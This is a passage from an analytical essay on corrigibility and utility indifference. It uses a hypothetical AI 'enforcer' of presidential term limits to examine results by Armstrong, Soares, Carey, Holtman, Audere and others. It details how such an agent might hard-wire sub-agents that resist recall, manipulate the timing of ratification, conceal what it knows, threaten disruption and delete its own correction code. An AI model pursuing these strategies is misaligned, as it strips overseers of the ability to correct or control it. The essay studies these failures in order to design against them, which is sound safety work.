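The compensation is a bonus of v0 minus a penalty of v1. Hard-wiring raises the bonus from 100 to 101 and cuts the penalty from 60 to 0, so the compensation rises by 61 points. Sixty of those points offset the loss under the amended rule, and the other one matches the gain under the original rule. If the monitors did so much harm that v1 fell to −1,000,000, the compensation would rise to 1,000,101 and the enforcer would still expect 101 points after ratification.

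The refund is a by-product of something the designers want. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that a corrective reward should cancel any benefit an agent could get by using its early actions to prepare for its later goal. With this correction, their robot no longer hands out wristbands at the door in order to sell more drinks later at the bar. But the correction also makes up for any harm the robot does to its later goal, so it would pour away the bar's stock if that earned it even a tiny bonus at the door.

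Armstrong's 2015 paper contains a lemma to the same effect. An agent that knows its goal will soon change is indifferent between actions that affect only the value of the new goal. Armstrong accepts that the agent will therefore sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though possibly an undesirable one. He also suggests that a small tweak might solve some other problems, including the agent creating sub-agents that lack the updating component, but he doesn't say what the tweak is. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version averts this failure, which is hard to reconcile with his lemma.

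The defect is hard to remove because, as Soares and colleagues found, the condition on sub-agents is in tension with full pursuit of the original goal. An enforcer that fully pursued U0 until ratification would take the extra point.

### After ratification

Suppose the citizens ratify the amendment and the president applies to stand for a third term. The enforcer now acts only on U1, so it puts her on the ballot. The monitors find two earlier terms in her record and remove her name. The enforcer restores it, and the monitors remove it again.

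The enforcer would recall the monitors if it could, because every wrongly refused candidate lowers U1 and the compensation is already fixed. But v1 already includes the effect of whatever the enforcer will do after ratification, so a value of 0 means that no recall would help. If a recall were possible and lowered U1 by only 10 points, v1 would be 50 and the compensation 51. The enforcer would still expect 101 points from hard-wired monitors, so it would still build them, but the citizens would lose 10 points of enforcement instead of 60.

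How much damage the monitors do therefore depends largely on whether the enforcer can recall them, and before ratification it has no reason to accept a lower score for that ability. A recall switch that lowered U0 by 0.1 would reduce the enforcer's score to 100.9, so the enforcer would leave it out. Carey and Everitt's model allows for this by separating the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and all its sub-agents actually stop. Their proof that utility indifference can give humans control assumes that the agent's earlier work leaves it able to obey, which is false if the agent has built hard-wired monitors.

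The monitors might also resist recall. A monitor built to withstand forged register entries may ignore a genuine recall order, because an enforcer that admits third-term candidates after an amendment behaves just like one that a corrupt president has captured. If the monitors are capable agents that maximize U0, they have the same reason to prevent their recall as the enforcer had to obstruct the amendment.

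Even monitors that accept a recall may apply the old rule for a while. In Holtman's simulated car factory, the agent can build a second assembly line under a sub-agent that responds to a stop signal one step late. An agent without compensation sends the signal just before the button press. The compensated agent waits until afterwards, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars. The republic's enforcer would likewise not send a recall order before ratification. If nominations opened that day, its monitors could refuse the first third-term candidates. The republic could avoid this by having amendments take effect a few weeks after ratification.

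### Matching the enforcer's best alternative

Carey's shutdown model, in which a trivial reward makes a compensated system avoid its button, also applies to sub-agents. Carey points out that avoiding the button is equivalent to the system removing the parts of itself that would carry out a shutdown. A form of indifference that permits this will not make the system keep shutdown working in its sub-agents either.

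In that version, the reward for shutting down matches what the system could still get once it has reached the button, and leaves out what it could have gained by going another way. Carey therefore considers a version that gives the system the reward it would have received if it had avoided shutdown. For the republic, this would raise the score for amendable monitors to 101, the same as for hard-wired ones.

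The enforcer would then be indifferent between hard-wiring its monitors and keeping them amendable. Carey objects that if a system is always exactly indifferent, its choice will often be undefined, and leaves the problem unresolved. The designers could require the enforcer to build the amendable monitor whenever the two options tie. This seems less drastic than the rule Carey rejects, under which the system defers to a human in every tie, because the enforcer would still make its other decisions itself.

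The compensation might also reward the enforcer for inventing better ways to escape amendment, even if it never used them. If it designed a hard-wired monitor worth 110 points, the designers would have to give it 110 points for building the amendable one instead.

### Counting the amended rule in advance

Causal indifference, which adds up utility in two imagined cases, has no compensation term and so avoids the refund. Carey and Everitt show that it gives an agent a reason to avoid building sub-agents that it cannot shut down. In the republic, amendable monitors score 160 points across the two cases (100 + 60) and hard-wired ones score 101 (101 + 0), so a causally indifferent enforcer keeps its monitors amendable.

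The designers can also weight the two cases. With weights of 0.6 for not-A and 0.4 for A, the totals are 84 and 60.6, the same as for the uncompensated enforcer. But these weights stay fixed whatever happens in the campaign, so the enforcer gains nothing by reducing the real probability of ratification. Obstructing the vote would lower the total to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 55 = 79.

However, the designers must again decide how many points of U1 are worth one point of U0. If they divided every U1 score by 100, the unweighted totals would be 100.6 for amendable monitors and 101 for hard-wired ones, and the enforcer would hard-wire them. Carey and Everitt's guarantee likewise requires a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. With utility indifference, the designers did not have to make this choice because U1 was cancelled before ratification, but because of that cancellation, the monitors' damage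 does not lower the enforcer's score.

Holtman tests a simpler compromise, in which the agent receives only 90 per cent of the compensation. For the republic, an action that left the probability of ratification at 0.4 would then be worth 0.96 × v0 + 0.04 × v1. Amendable monitors would score 98.4 and hard-wired ones 96.96. The enforcer would still build monitors that gained it 1 point of U0 if they destroyed fewer than 24 points of U1.

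Partial compensation also brings back a weak motive to interfere, as Holtman found in his simulation. With amendable monitors, ratification would be worth 96 points to the enforcer and non-ratification 100. If obstructing the vote reduced the chance of ratification by 0.3, the enforcer would do it as long as it lost less than 1.2 points from its other work. Without any compensation, it would accept a loss of up to 12 points.

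### A penalty for monitors that nobody can amend

A designer who wanted to keep full compensation could instead penalize the enforcer for building hard-wired monitors. The penalty would have to be in U0, because the compensation would cancel out any penalty in U1.

Holtman's penalty subtracts 10,000 points whenever an agent with the shutdown goal, started in the current situation, could not reach a score of at least 5. The penalty does not depend on when anyone presses the button, so it gives the agent no reason to influence the press. Without the penalty, Holtman's agent is indifferent between a second assembly line that it can stop and an equally expensive one that it cannot, but the penalty makes it build the one it can stop. The penalty also makes the agent give up one car to protect equipment that it will need only after the press.

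For the republic, the penalty could apply whenever a new enforcer with goal U1 would have an expected score below 50 points. This would rule out the hard-wired monitors in the example, but not monitors that cut expected U1 from 60 to 51.

The penalty would also miss any harm that U1 does not measure. Holtman describes a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. His shutdown goal counts finished cars, so the agent has no incentive to ensure this sub-agent can stop. The republic's enforcer might build a program that warns printers and banks not to deal with anyone seeking a third term. If U1 measures only whether the enforcer admits the right candidates, the program could keep scaring suppliers away from third-term candidates after ratification without lowering the score.

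Holtman expects advanced agents to keep most of their sub-agents controllable anyway. Such agents will be unsure which sub-goals they will need to pursue later, so they will benefit from building sub-agents that they can stop or redirect. This is plausible for the republic's monitors, since methods of evading the term limit will change. But the enforcer could keep a monitor's methods updatable and still hard-code the number two as the limit. The expected benefit of flexibility comes from tasks that serve U0, which do not include changing the term limit.

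Holtman also suggests making components with built-in stop functions the easiest way to build a sub-agent. If the republic supplied free monitoring software that read the current rule from the register, and writing a hard-wired replacement took 3 points of work, hard-wired monitors would be worth 98 points and the enforcer would use the free software. This is probably the most practical remedy while custom software takes a lot of work to write. An enforcer that could write its own monitors with almost no work would go back to hard-wiring them.

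### What counts as a sub-agent

To prohibit sub-agents that cannot be amended, a designer has to define what a sub-agent is. *Corrigibility thoughts I* argues that defining one may be impossible. It imagines an AI system that maximizes paperclips and may later have to maximize staples. The system can buy shares in a paperclip company without the right to resell them, or hand the investment to a sub-agent that will only ever maximize paperclips. The two choices have the same effect, but only the second creates a sub-agent.

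The republic's enforcer has similar options. It could set up the ballot database so that the field for a candidate's previous terms accepts only zero or one, or sign a ten-year contract with a printer that refuses to put third-term candidates on ballot papers. Both would keep enforcing the original rule after its repeal, even though neither is an agent.

Requiring the enforcer to keep its options open would not be enough. In the essay's example, a flexible choice yields either 101 or 0 points for paperclips and either −1,000,000 or −999,000 for staples. This choice leaves the widest range of outcomes open but is disastrous if the goal changes to staples. For the republic, the equivalent might be a monitor with a recall switch that also erases the electoral roll. The essay concludes that the system must care at least a little about the later goal from the start. Causal indifference meets this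 condition, but full compensation does not.

A broad definition would also cause trouble. Holtman imagines an agent that founds and subsidizes a hobby club whose members build petrol engines. When somebody presses the button, the agent should presumably stop the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club. The enforcer might similarly have founded a citizens' group that reports evasions of the two-term limit. After ratification, the group's members would still be entitled to campaign against third-term candidates. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point for drawing the boundary. On that basis, the enforcer would have to recall its own software and stop funding the group, but leave the members alone.

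Making each monitor indifferent to its own amendment would not solve the problem either. *Indifference*, an essay about systems with several agents, describes two self-driving cars that train for a race on an icy track. When one skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice, because it gains when its rival slows down. Two monitors that competed for computing time could have a similar reason to get each other's rules changed. The essay's solution is to compensate every agent for changes to any agent's goal. A commenter objects that agents that join later could upset this balance, a serious problem for an enforcer that keeps building monitors. One later design extends the same requirement to every agent that a corrigible agent creates, so it does not rely on a fixed list of agents.

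### How much to spend on amendable monitors

Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour. The indifferent enforcer devotes no time or effort to keeping its monitors amendable. With weights of 0.6 on U0 and 0.4 on U1, the causally indifferent enforcer would give up almost 40 points of U0 to save 60 points of U1. Citizens might find that excessive if the amendment was likely to fail, because it would greatly weaken enforcement of the rule still in force.

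The designers could avoid deciding how many points amendability is worth by making it a constraint. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes the agent's ordinary goal, but only among policies that meet their conditions for human control. One condition is that the agent and its sub-agents would certainly stop if a human told them to. In the republic, the enforcer could likewise choose only plans under which every monitor would switch to the amended rule if the citizens ratified it. It would then choose the amendable monitors, which score 100, and the extra point would not affect its choice.

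If the constraint requires certainty, though, the enforcer may never finish checking its monitors. Soares and colleagues feared the same waste from an agent that must preserve shutdown no matter what. The enforcer could stop checking sooner if each monitor needed only a 99 per cent chance of switching. But if it had a thousand monitors that barely met this standard, about ten would probably keep refusing third-term candidates.

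## Acting as if no amendment will come

The hard-wired monitors follow from a more general result. Soares and colleagues prove that before ratification, the indifferent enforcer acts exactly like a U0-maximizer that is certain no amendment will pass. It therefore does not prepare for an amendment, even one that everyone expects. It can also gain by getting an amendment passed whenever the original rule is about to fail.

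### Accurate forecasts and one-sided plans

The compensation does not change the enforcer's beliefs. If polls suggest a 95 per cent chance of ratification and officials ask for a forecast, the enforcer can answer 95 per cent. But it plans as if the amendment will not be ratified, so officials who inferred its forecast from its plans would wrongly conclude that it thought the amendment had no chance.

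Suppose the three-term rule will require new forms and retrained clerks. Preparing them before the vote would take 1 point from the enforcer's other work and add 30 points of U1 if the amendment passed. With ratification 95 per cent likely, the preparations are worth 0.95 × 30 − 1 = 27.5 points to anyone who counts both rules. The indifferent enforcer expects 99 points if it prepares and 100 if it doesn't, so it prepares nothing. When the amendment is ratified, it starts to maximize U1 with clerks who know only the old rule.

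The enforcer also accepts commitments that are beneficial only if the original rule stands. Suppose a software company offers a discount on ten years of two-term checks. The discount is worth 1 point if the rule stays in force, but a cancellation fee takes away 50 points if it changes. The contract has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 50 = −47.45 points. The enforcer signs it because expected U0 given not-A rises from 100 to 101 and the compensation offsets the loss from the fee. A supplier who knew how the enforcer worked could write such contracts to collect the fees.

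Ignoring a likely amendment has one advantage, since an enforcer that considered the polls might stop investigating evasions it expected to become legal within weeks.

### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this behaviour effective disbelief and treat it as something a designer might want. They compare two agents that can bet on a coin. One is certain the coin will land tails, so it bets on tails at any odds. The other has accurate beliefs but receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has staked. It also bets on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

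The algebra is short. Let p be the probability of an event Z, and let V be the agent's expected reward if Z does not happen. An agent that disbelieves in Z maximizes V. An agent that receives a constant c whenever Z happens maximizes

p × c + (1 − p) × V

Both agents choose the policy with the highest V if neither can change p (Theorem 13 in the paper). Ratification does not meet this condition because it is not unriggable: the enforcer can affect its probability. The compensation removes the need for the condition by replacing c with V, which here is expected U0 given not-A. The whole expression then equals V whatever p is, so the enforcer acts as if ratification will not happen, even though it could bring it about.

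Armstrong and O'Rourke use effective disbelief to stop their concert robot from giving wristbands to minors. If the robot's rewards count only for the 1 per cent of guests whom human staff check, it acts as if a human will check everyone, and gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. The republic could use the same method to make its enforcer treat every decision as one that auditors will inspect. Disbelief in amendments is harder to justify, because the republic needs the enforcer to be ready for them.

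### Why indifference conflicts with sensible betting

A designer might hope to keep the indifference and remove the bad bets. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that no agent can always satisfy both of the following conditions unless its preferences go round in a circle:

1. **Sane pure bets.** If two actions give an event the same probability and one has higher expected utility, the agent prefers that one.
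2. **Weak indifference.** If one action has higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that one, whatever the two actions do to the event's probability.

An agent that violated the second condition would sometimes give up utility just to make the event more or less likely.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent should not care which, but it may send a courier to one of the countries to bet against that country, for a fee of 0.1. The courier also tries to persuade that country's king to surrender, which leaves the country only a 10 per cent chance of winning.

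| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, Northland will probably lose, so an agent that makes sane pure bets should bet on Southland. But sending that bet to Southland saves the fee and is better by 0.1 whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to send it there. Southland will then probably lose, so the agent should bet on Northland instead. Sending the Northland bet to Northland is again better by 0.1 whoever wins, returning the agent to where it began. Audere shows how to construct a similar choice for any utility function that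 gives at least two outcomes different values.

The design in Soares and colleagues' paper avoids the circle by giving up sane pure bets. Audere imagines a bet in a sealed container that nobody will open until long after the agent's possible shutdown, so the bet cannot affect whether the agent is shut down. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. A paperclip-making agent with this design would accept the bet even if a press was almost certain. The republic's software contract is the same kind of bet.

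Readers of the proof questioned whether sane pure bets are desirable. One imagined an AI system that could raise human intelligence through careful studies, or faster through a virus that also made people never want to shut it down. Both plans carry almost no risk of shutdown, so the first condition favours the virus. This example shows that an agent can bet sensibly and still be dangerous, but it doesn't make the bad bets harmless. Another reader did not want an AI system to plan for good outcomes for itself after a shutdown. Audere replied that a system without such plans would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the button. This second objection is weaker for amendments, because the enforcer has to keep working after ratification and will need whatever it staked.

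Audere recommends looking for designs that break one of the conditions in a clear and limited way. The republic could cap the total loss that the enforcer's commitments would cause after an amendment. A cap of 5 points would rule out the software contract. The cap would have to apply to all commitments together, since fifty contracts that each lose 1 point would do the same damage.

### Tying ratification to bad news

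An enforcer that acts as if no amendment will come can also raise its expected utility by controlling when amendments happen. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. It can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

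Suppose the republic's president has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office unlawfully after her second term. U0 is 100 if she leaves and 0 if she stays. An amendment to legalize her stay has a 40 per cent chance of ratification whether or not she leaves, and the amended rule is worth 60 points. If the enforcer does not interfere with the vote, expected U0 given not-A is 50.

Suppose the enforcer can arrange for the amendment to pass if and only if the president stays. The enforcer might keep the petition ready, hurry it through if she refuses to go, and let it lapse if she leaves. She then leaves in every future without an amendment, so expected U0 given not-A is 100. When she stays, the amendment passes, and a compensation of 40 raises the amended rule's 60 points to 100. The enforcer's expected score doubles from 50 to 100, but the president is just as likely to stay as before.

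The arrangement also removes the enforcer's reason to protect the term limit. Without the arrangement, extra security that cut the chance of an unlawful stay from 50 to 10 per cent would be worth 40 points. With it, the score is already 100, so the enforcer would give up no points for the same security. Its score would be the same if the president had a 99 per cent chance of staying. Compensation makes the problem worse here but did not create it. The uncompensated enforcer would also make the arrangement, because it scores a lawful third term above an unlawful one, but its expected score would rise by only 26 points, from 54 to 80.

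Soares and colleagues describe two other forms of the same behaviour. In the first, an agent that cannot reach its own button may commit itself to destructive actions after bad luck, so that people will press the button for it. The republic's enforcer could threaten that, if the president stayed, it would close government offices until citizens legalized her stay. In the second, an agent gains by preventing a press that would follow good news. If citizens were inclined to relax the term limit after a president had left on time, the futures without an amendment would mostly be bad ones, so the enforcer would have a reason to change how citizens react to a peaceful departure.

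The authors compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken them. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The enforcer treats the amendment's failure as good news about the president and acts to make that news as good as possible.

Replacing the compensation with fixed weights does not solve the problem. An article on the reference site Arbital describes an agent that gives futures with a button press a total weight of 25 per cent, however likely the press is. An asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth, so the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every future without a press, and the agent acts as if it had deflected the asteroid. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the republic's enforcer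 would still raise its score from 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54 to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, because it can choose which futures count as the ones without an amendment.

### The policy counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose replacing ratification with Y, the event that the amendment would have passed if the enforcer had followed a fixed default policy. The enforcer maximizes U1 if Y is true and U0 if Y is false, weighting them by probability if it is unsure. Since Y depends on the default policy and not on what the enforcer does, the enforcer's actions can't change Y's probability.

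For the concert robot, Y means that the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for identification. A robot that followed this default would annoy every guest and average −1 point per guest. But the designers only need the default to identify the right guests, and checking identification always reveals a guest's age. The robot no longer gains anything by giving wristbands to minors, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

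If the default policy for the republic is ordinary work, Y has a probability of 0.4 whatever the enforcer arranges. The enforcer's expected score is 54 with or without the arrangement, so any effort it puts into the arrangement is wasted.

However, the citizens' actual vote no longer controls the enforcer. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their method does not suit people who want to use the event to control the agent in the real world. Suppose again that the enforcer's audits cut the chance of ratification from 0.4 to 0.3. In about one campaign in ten, the citizens would reject an amendment they would have accepted without the audits, and the enforcer would admit third-term candidates despite the rejection.

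A narrow vote could produce the opposite error. Suppose the amendment passes by a few thousand votes, and the enforcer estimates a 45 per cent chance that it would have passed under the default policy. With the scores from the archive example, refusing a third-term candidate is worth 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 50 = 77.5 points, and admitting the candidate is worth 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 60 = 76.5. The enforcer therefore refuses the candidate even though the amendment is in force.

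The default policy is also hard to choose. If the designers chose a policy of doing nothing, the president could intimidate voters unopposed in the imagined campaign, and Y might be true only because she did. The policy counterfactual therefore seems unsuitable for controlling the enforcer. It might still help a court decide whether the enforcer's conduct changed the result of a vote and whether to order a new one.

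### The causal counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a second method, the causal counterfactual, to preserve actual control. It uses two events, Y1 and Y0, that the agent cannot influence. For the republic, the probability of Y1 must never exceed the lowest probability of ratification that the enforcer could bring about, and the probability of Y0 must never exceed the lowest probability of non-ratification that it could bring about. The enforcer receives U1 if Y1 happens, U0 if Y0 happens, and nothing otherwise.

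In the concert example, a human checks the guest in both events, finding them old enough in one and too young in the other. The check determines whether the guest keeps a wristband, whatever the robot did. Only 1 per cent of guests affect the robot's reward, but the robot can't rule out a check on any of them, so it treats every guest correctly.

The republic could draw lots after each campaign, giving a citizens' jury a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding on the amendment in place of the referendum. Y1 would be the event that the jury decides and adopts the amendment, and Y0 the event that it decides and rejects it. If the jury would adopt the amendment with probability 0.4, the enforcer's expected score is 0.01 × 54 = 0.54. The arrangement cannot raise this score. When the jury rejects the amendment, the hurried petition has no effect and the president still stays half the time.

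The actual result of the vote still determines which utility the enforcer maximizes. Once ratification is certain, Y0 is impossible and only Y1 can still matter, so by Theorem 11 the enforcer maximizes U1. If the amendment has certainly failed, it maximizes U0. The enforcer would also prepare for amendments to some extent, because U1 counts before the vote.

The conditions are very hard for a republic to meet. The enforcer must not be able to influence the jurors, but they read the same reports as everyone else, so they might have to vote before the campaign begins, without hearing the debate. The jury's decision must also be statistically independent of the enforcer's score. But a popular president would be more likely to win over the jury and could more easily stay in office unlawfully.

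The method's third condition is that Y0 and Y1 are never both impossible. If the enforcer learned that the referendum had decided the matter, neither event could happen, every action would score zero, and it would have no reason to enforce either rule. Officials would therefore have to hide from the enforcer whether the voters or the jury had made the decision. Because the enforcer reads what the public reads, they would probably have to hide it from the public too, and few citizens would accept a constitutional change without knowing who had decided it.

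### Ignoring effects through the vote

Causal indifference has the same aim but doesn't use a jury. The idea comes from Chris Olah, and Jessica Taylor formalized it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In one of the post's examples, an AI system maximizes its reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the source code that calculates the reward, so it has no incentive to rewrite that code. The republic's enforcer would likewise ignore any effect it has through the vote.

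The enforcer imagines that somebody sets the result to not-A by hand and leaves everything earlier unchanged. A hurried petition then achieves nothing and the president stays half the time, so expected U0 is 50 with or without the arrangement. If somebody sets the result to A, the amended rule is worth 60. Weighting these values by 0.6 and 0.4 gives a total of 54 either way. After a real amendment, the enforcer follows U1, so the citizens keep control through their vote.

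This enforcer still violates sane pure bets, as Audere's proof implies it must, but its losses are limited. It bets as if the chance of ratification were always 0.4. If the real chance is 0.95, it will accept an even bet of 1 point that the amendment will fail, because it values the bet at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. The true expected value is −0.9 points. But it rejects the software contract, which it values at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 50 = −19.4 points.

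The enforcer also responds poorly to signs that an amendment is coming. A commenter on Taylor's post would prefer an agent that reacts to signs of a coming shutdown and limits the damage, but does not try to influence the button. With fixed weights, the enforcer prepares no more for an amendment when support for it is at 95 per cent than when it is at 10. The designers could let the weights follow the polls, but then the enforcer would gain by moving the polls towards whichever rule scored higher.

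The Arbital article raises the related suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world little or no probability. Suppose that 80 per cent of voters have approved the amendment and officials are about to register it. The enforcer still gives a weight of 0.6 to a future in which the register stays blank. It might divert staff to prepare for riots over the missing entry, even though these are extremely unlikely. A designer could reduce this waste by updating the weights once the votes are in, if the enforcer could no longer affect the result. Carey and Everitt consider causal indifference an improvement on utility indifference, and that seems right for this example.

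### Calculating the compensation at ratification

A simpler repair keeps the compensation but changes when it is calculated. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to that material, an AI system that acts as if nobody could press its button has an incentive, after every setback, to terrify its users into pressing it. A reader replied that utility indifference with a known adjustment fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals without giving the system a reason to control the switch.

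In the reader's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10. The payment depends on Bob's position and the traffic when she presses the button. It does not make up for time he has already lost in a traffic jam, so he gains nothing by having her press the button after a delay.

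The same adjustment works for the president. By the time the legalizing amendment passes, she has already stayed in office, and expected U0 without an amendment is 0. The compensation therefore reduces the amended rule's 60 points to 0. With the arrangement, the enforcer expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, the same as if it left the vote alone. The actual vote still decides which rule the enforcer applies.

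Armstrong's original construction already contains this idea, because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the event. But the arrangement makes ratification certain if the president stays, so there are no worlds without an amendment to compare. The enforcer would have to estimate what would have happened if the amendment had failed even though the president stayed. Armstrong's device for randomly blocking the notice would make that estimate well defined.

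The calculation must also use everything the enforcer knows. Suppose the enforcer learns in advance from its monitors whether the president will stay, but the compensation depends only on public records, which still show an even chance. If she will leave, the enforcer lets the amendment lapse and scores 100. If she will stay, it hurries the amendment through before the public finds out, and receives compensation that brings its score to 50. Its expected score is 75, so it has a reason to make the arrangement and to keep what it knows secret.

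The reader's claim therefore holds for this example if the compensation reflects everything the enforcer knows. But the claim covers only the motive to control the vote. The reader notes that Bob would not give up even one second to take a route that passed close to both destinations. The republic's enforcer would likewise leave its clerks untrained and sign the software contract, because the compensation would still make up for the losses after ratification. Designers who chose this repair would have to require preparations separately, for example by having the electoral commission train the clerks and approve any contract that lasts beyond the next possible vote.

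## Whether indifference survives self-modification

Every repair so far works only while the compensation term stays in the enforcer's program. An enforcer that can write its own monitors can probably also rewrite itself. If it has no reason to keep the term, it might drop it for a trivial saving. If it has a positive reason to remove or change the term, it would give up points to do so. Designers might prevent the first case with a small incentive to keep the term, but they would need a different formula to prevent the second.

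### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an agent that maximizes one reward function, R, until time t and another, R′, afterwards. Just after t, the agent receives a one-off corrective reward:

C = V*(R) − V(R′, π)

V*(R) is the most the agent could expect under R from its position at that moment. V(R′, π) is what it expects under R′ if it follows its own policy, π. In the republic, R is U0 and R′ is U1, so C is 100 − 60 = 40. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent chooses the best actions for R up to time t and the best actions for R′ afterward.

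They then remark that C is not stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. C makes up for any reward the agent loses under R′ when it changes its program, just as the compensation made up for the damage done by hard-wired monitors. The remark is clearly right about a deletion that takes effect after ratification, because the compensation is a fixed number by then and the enforcer admits third-term candidates with or without it.

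Deleting the compensation term before the vote would lower the enforcer's score. Without the term, the rewritten enforcer would obstruct the vote by ordering the extra checks on the campaign's paperwork. The present enforcer decides whether to rewrite itself, and it scores obstruction at 95 and leaving the vote alone at 100, so it would lose 5 points by deleting the term. This protection depends on how much enforcement work obstruction disrupts. If obstruction lost only a tenth of a point, the present enforcer would delete the term whenever doing so saved more than that.

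To make the term more stable, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full forecast:

C = V*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′, π)

Here ε is a small positive number, and the enforcer in effect keeps that fraction of whatever it earns from the amended rule. If ε is 0.01, ratification is worth 100.6 points and non-ratification is worth 100. The enforcer now loses a little if it damages its ability to apply the amended rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the agent would probably still behave as their theorem describes, but they don't prove it.

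The adjustment also gives the enforcer a slight stake in the vote. Raising the chance of ratification by 0.3 would gain it about 0.2 of a point, so it would promote the amendment if that took almost no effort. Whether the enforcer favors or opposes ratification depends on where the designers set the zero point of U1. If they subtracted 100 from every U1 score, ratification would be worth 99.6 and the enforcer would have a slight reason to obstruct it.

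### Fixed or recalculated compensation

According to the Arbital article, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein first argued that an agent would actively tamper with its compensation. They consider an agent that makes a series of decisions while the right amount of compensation keeps changing. The designers can write either a number or the rule for calculating it into the agent's goal, and both choices cause problems.

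Suppose the goal contains the number 40, and a court then closes a loophole, which raises expected U0 from 100 to 120. The amendment is now worth 60 + 40 = 100 points, compared with 120 without it. Leaving the vote alone is worth 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 100 = 112 points and obstructing it is worth 0.9 × 115 + 0.1 × 95 = 113, so the enforcer obstructs it.

Holtman's simulated car factory shows how precisely a number chosen in advance must be set. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car before the button press. It doesn't lobby if it earns exactly 2 points for each electric car after the press. At 1.5 points it lobbies to delay the press, and at 2.5 to bring it forward.

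The designers could have the program replace the compensation whenever circumstances change. After the ruling, the compensation would be 60 and the enforcer would leave the vote alone. But before the ruling, its goal still uses 40. If it expects the ruling, it can foresee that its later version will leave the vote alone. It scores that outcome at 112 and obstruction at 113, so it would give up almost a point to block the replacement. The Arbital article calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent, because it disapproves of later versions of itself that use a different compensation.

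Writing the calculation into the goal ends this conflict, since the earlier and later versions then score the future the same way. However, a recalculated compensation also makes up for any damage the enforcer does to its own code. Suppose the routine that reads the register and switches from U0 to U1 uses computing time worth half a point of U0. If the enforcer deletes the routine, it will go on refusing third-term candidates after ratification, so expected U1 falls from 60 to 0. But expected U0 rises to 100.5, and the compensation rises from 40 to 100.5. The enforcer then expects 100.5 points instead of 100 whether or not the amendment passes, so it deletes the routine.

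The Arbital article likewise concludes that a self-modifying agent of this kind will not retain its shutdown function. Armstrong and O'Rourke's adjustment would preserve the enforcer's routine only if ε were above about 2 per cent. The enforcer's only motive for removing the routine is the half-point saving. That motive is weak, but a program looking for efficiencies will often find savings that small.

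### Would an indifferent enforcer choose an indifferent successor?

Armstrong is more hopeful in his 2010 paper. He treats the correction as a filter, F, that turns an ordinary utility function into an indifferent one. Applying the filter again changes nothing, because once ratification and non-ratification are both worth 100, the correction is 100 − 100 = 0. Armstrong calls a function that F leaves unchanged F-invariant, and any such function is indifferent to the event, in this case ratification.

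An AI system that redesigns itself will adopt a new utility function if it expects the new one to serve its present goal better. Armstrong finds it intuitively evident that such a system would replace one F-invariant function with another, unless something specifically penalized indifference. His example is an agent that has sworn to blow up every AI system with an F-invariant function. In the republic, a party might penalize indifference by promising extra computing power to any enforcer whose utility function has no compensation term.

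But Armstrong warns that this assumption may not hold. A system could keep the filter but undermine its purpose, for instance by raising the utility of defection in worlds where the event never takes place. If the republic's event were the result of a referendum, a new utility function could give 100 points to either result and 130 to futures in which nobody held the referendum. An enforcer with this function would pass the test for indifference but still try to stop the referendum. The republic can avoid this problem by counting a campaign that never reaches a vote as not-A. Even then, a successor could be indifferent to ratification but count public meetings about term limits as a harm.

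Armstrong recommends coding the filter centrally and making it easy to verify, so that the system would find it hard to drop it unnoticed. That seems sensible, but inspectors would also have to examine the rest of the utility function. Armstrong also relies on intuition about what a system would choose, without calculating what it would lose by choosing differently.

### Holtman's proof

Holtman's 2019 paper does that calculation and finds that the agent has an incentive to protect its goal. He argues that the negative result in Soares and colleagues is partly due to their model, which places the utility function outside the world the agent acts on. Nothing in that world can alter the function, so the agent never needs to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent can overwrite it. The agent uses its current function to score every future, including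 those in which a successor acts on a different function.

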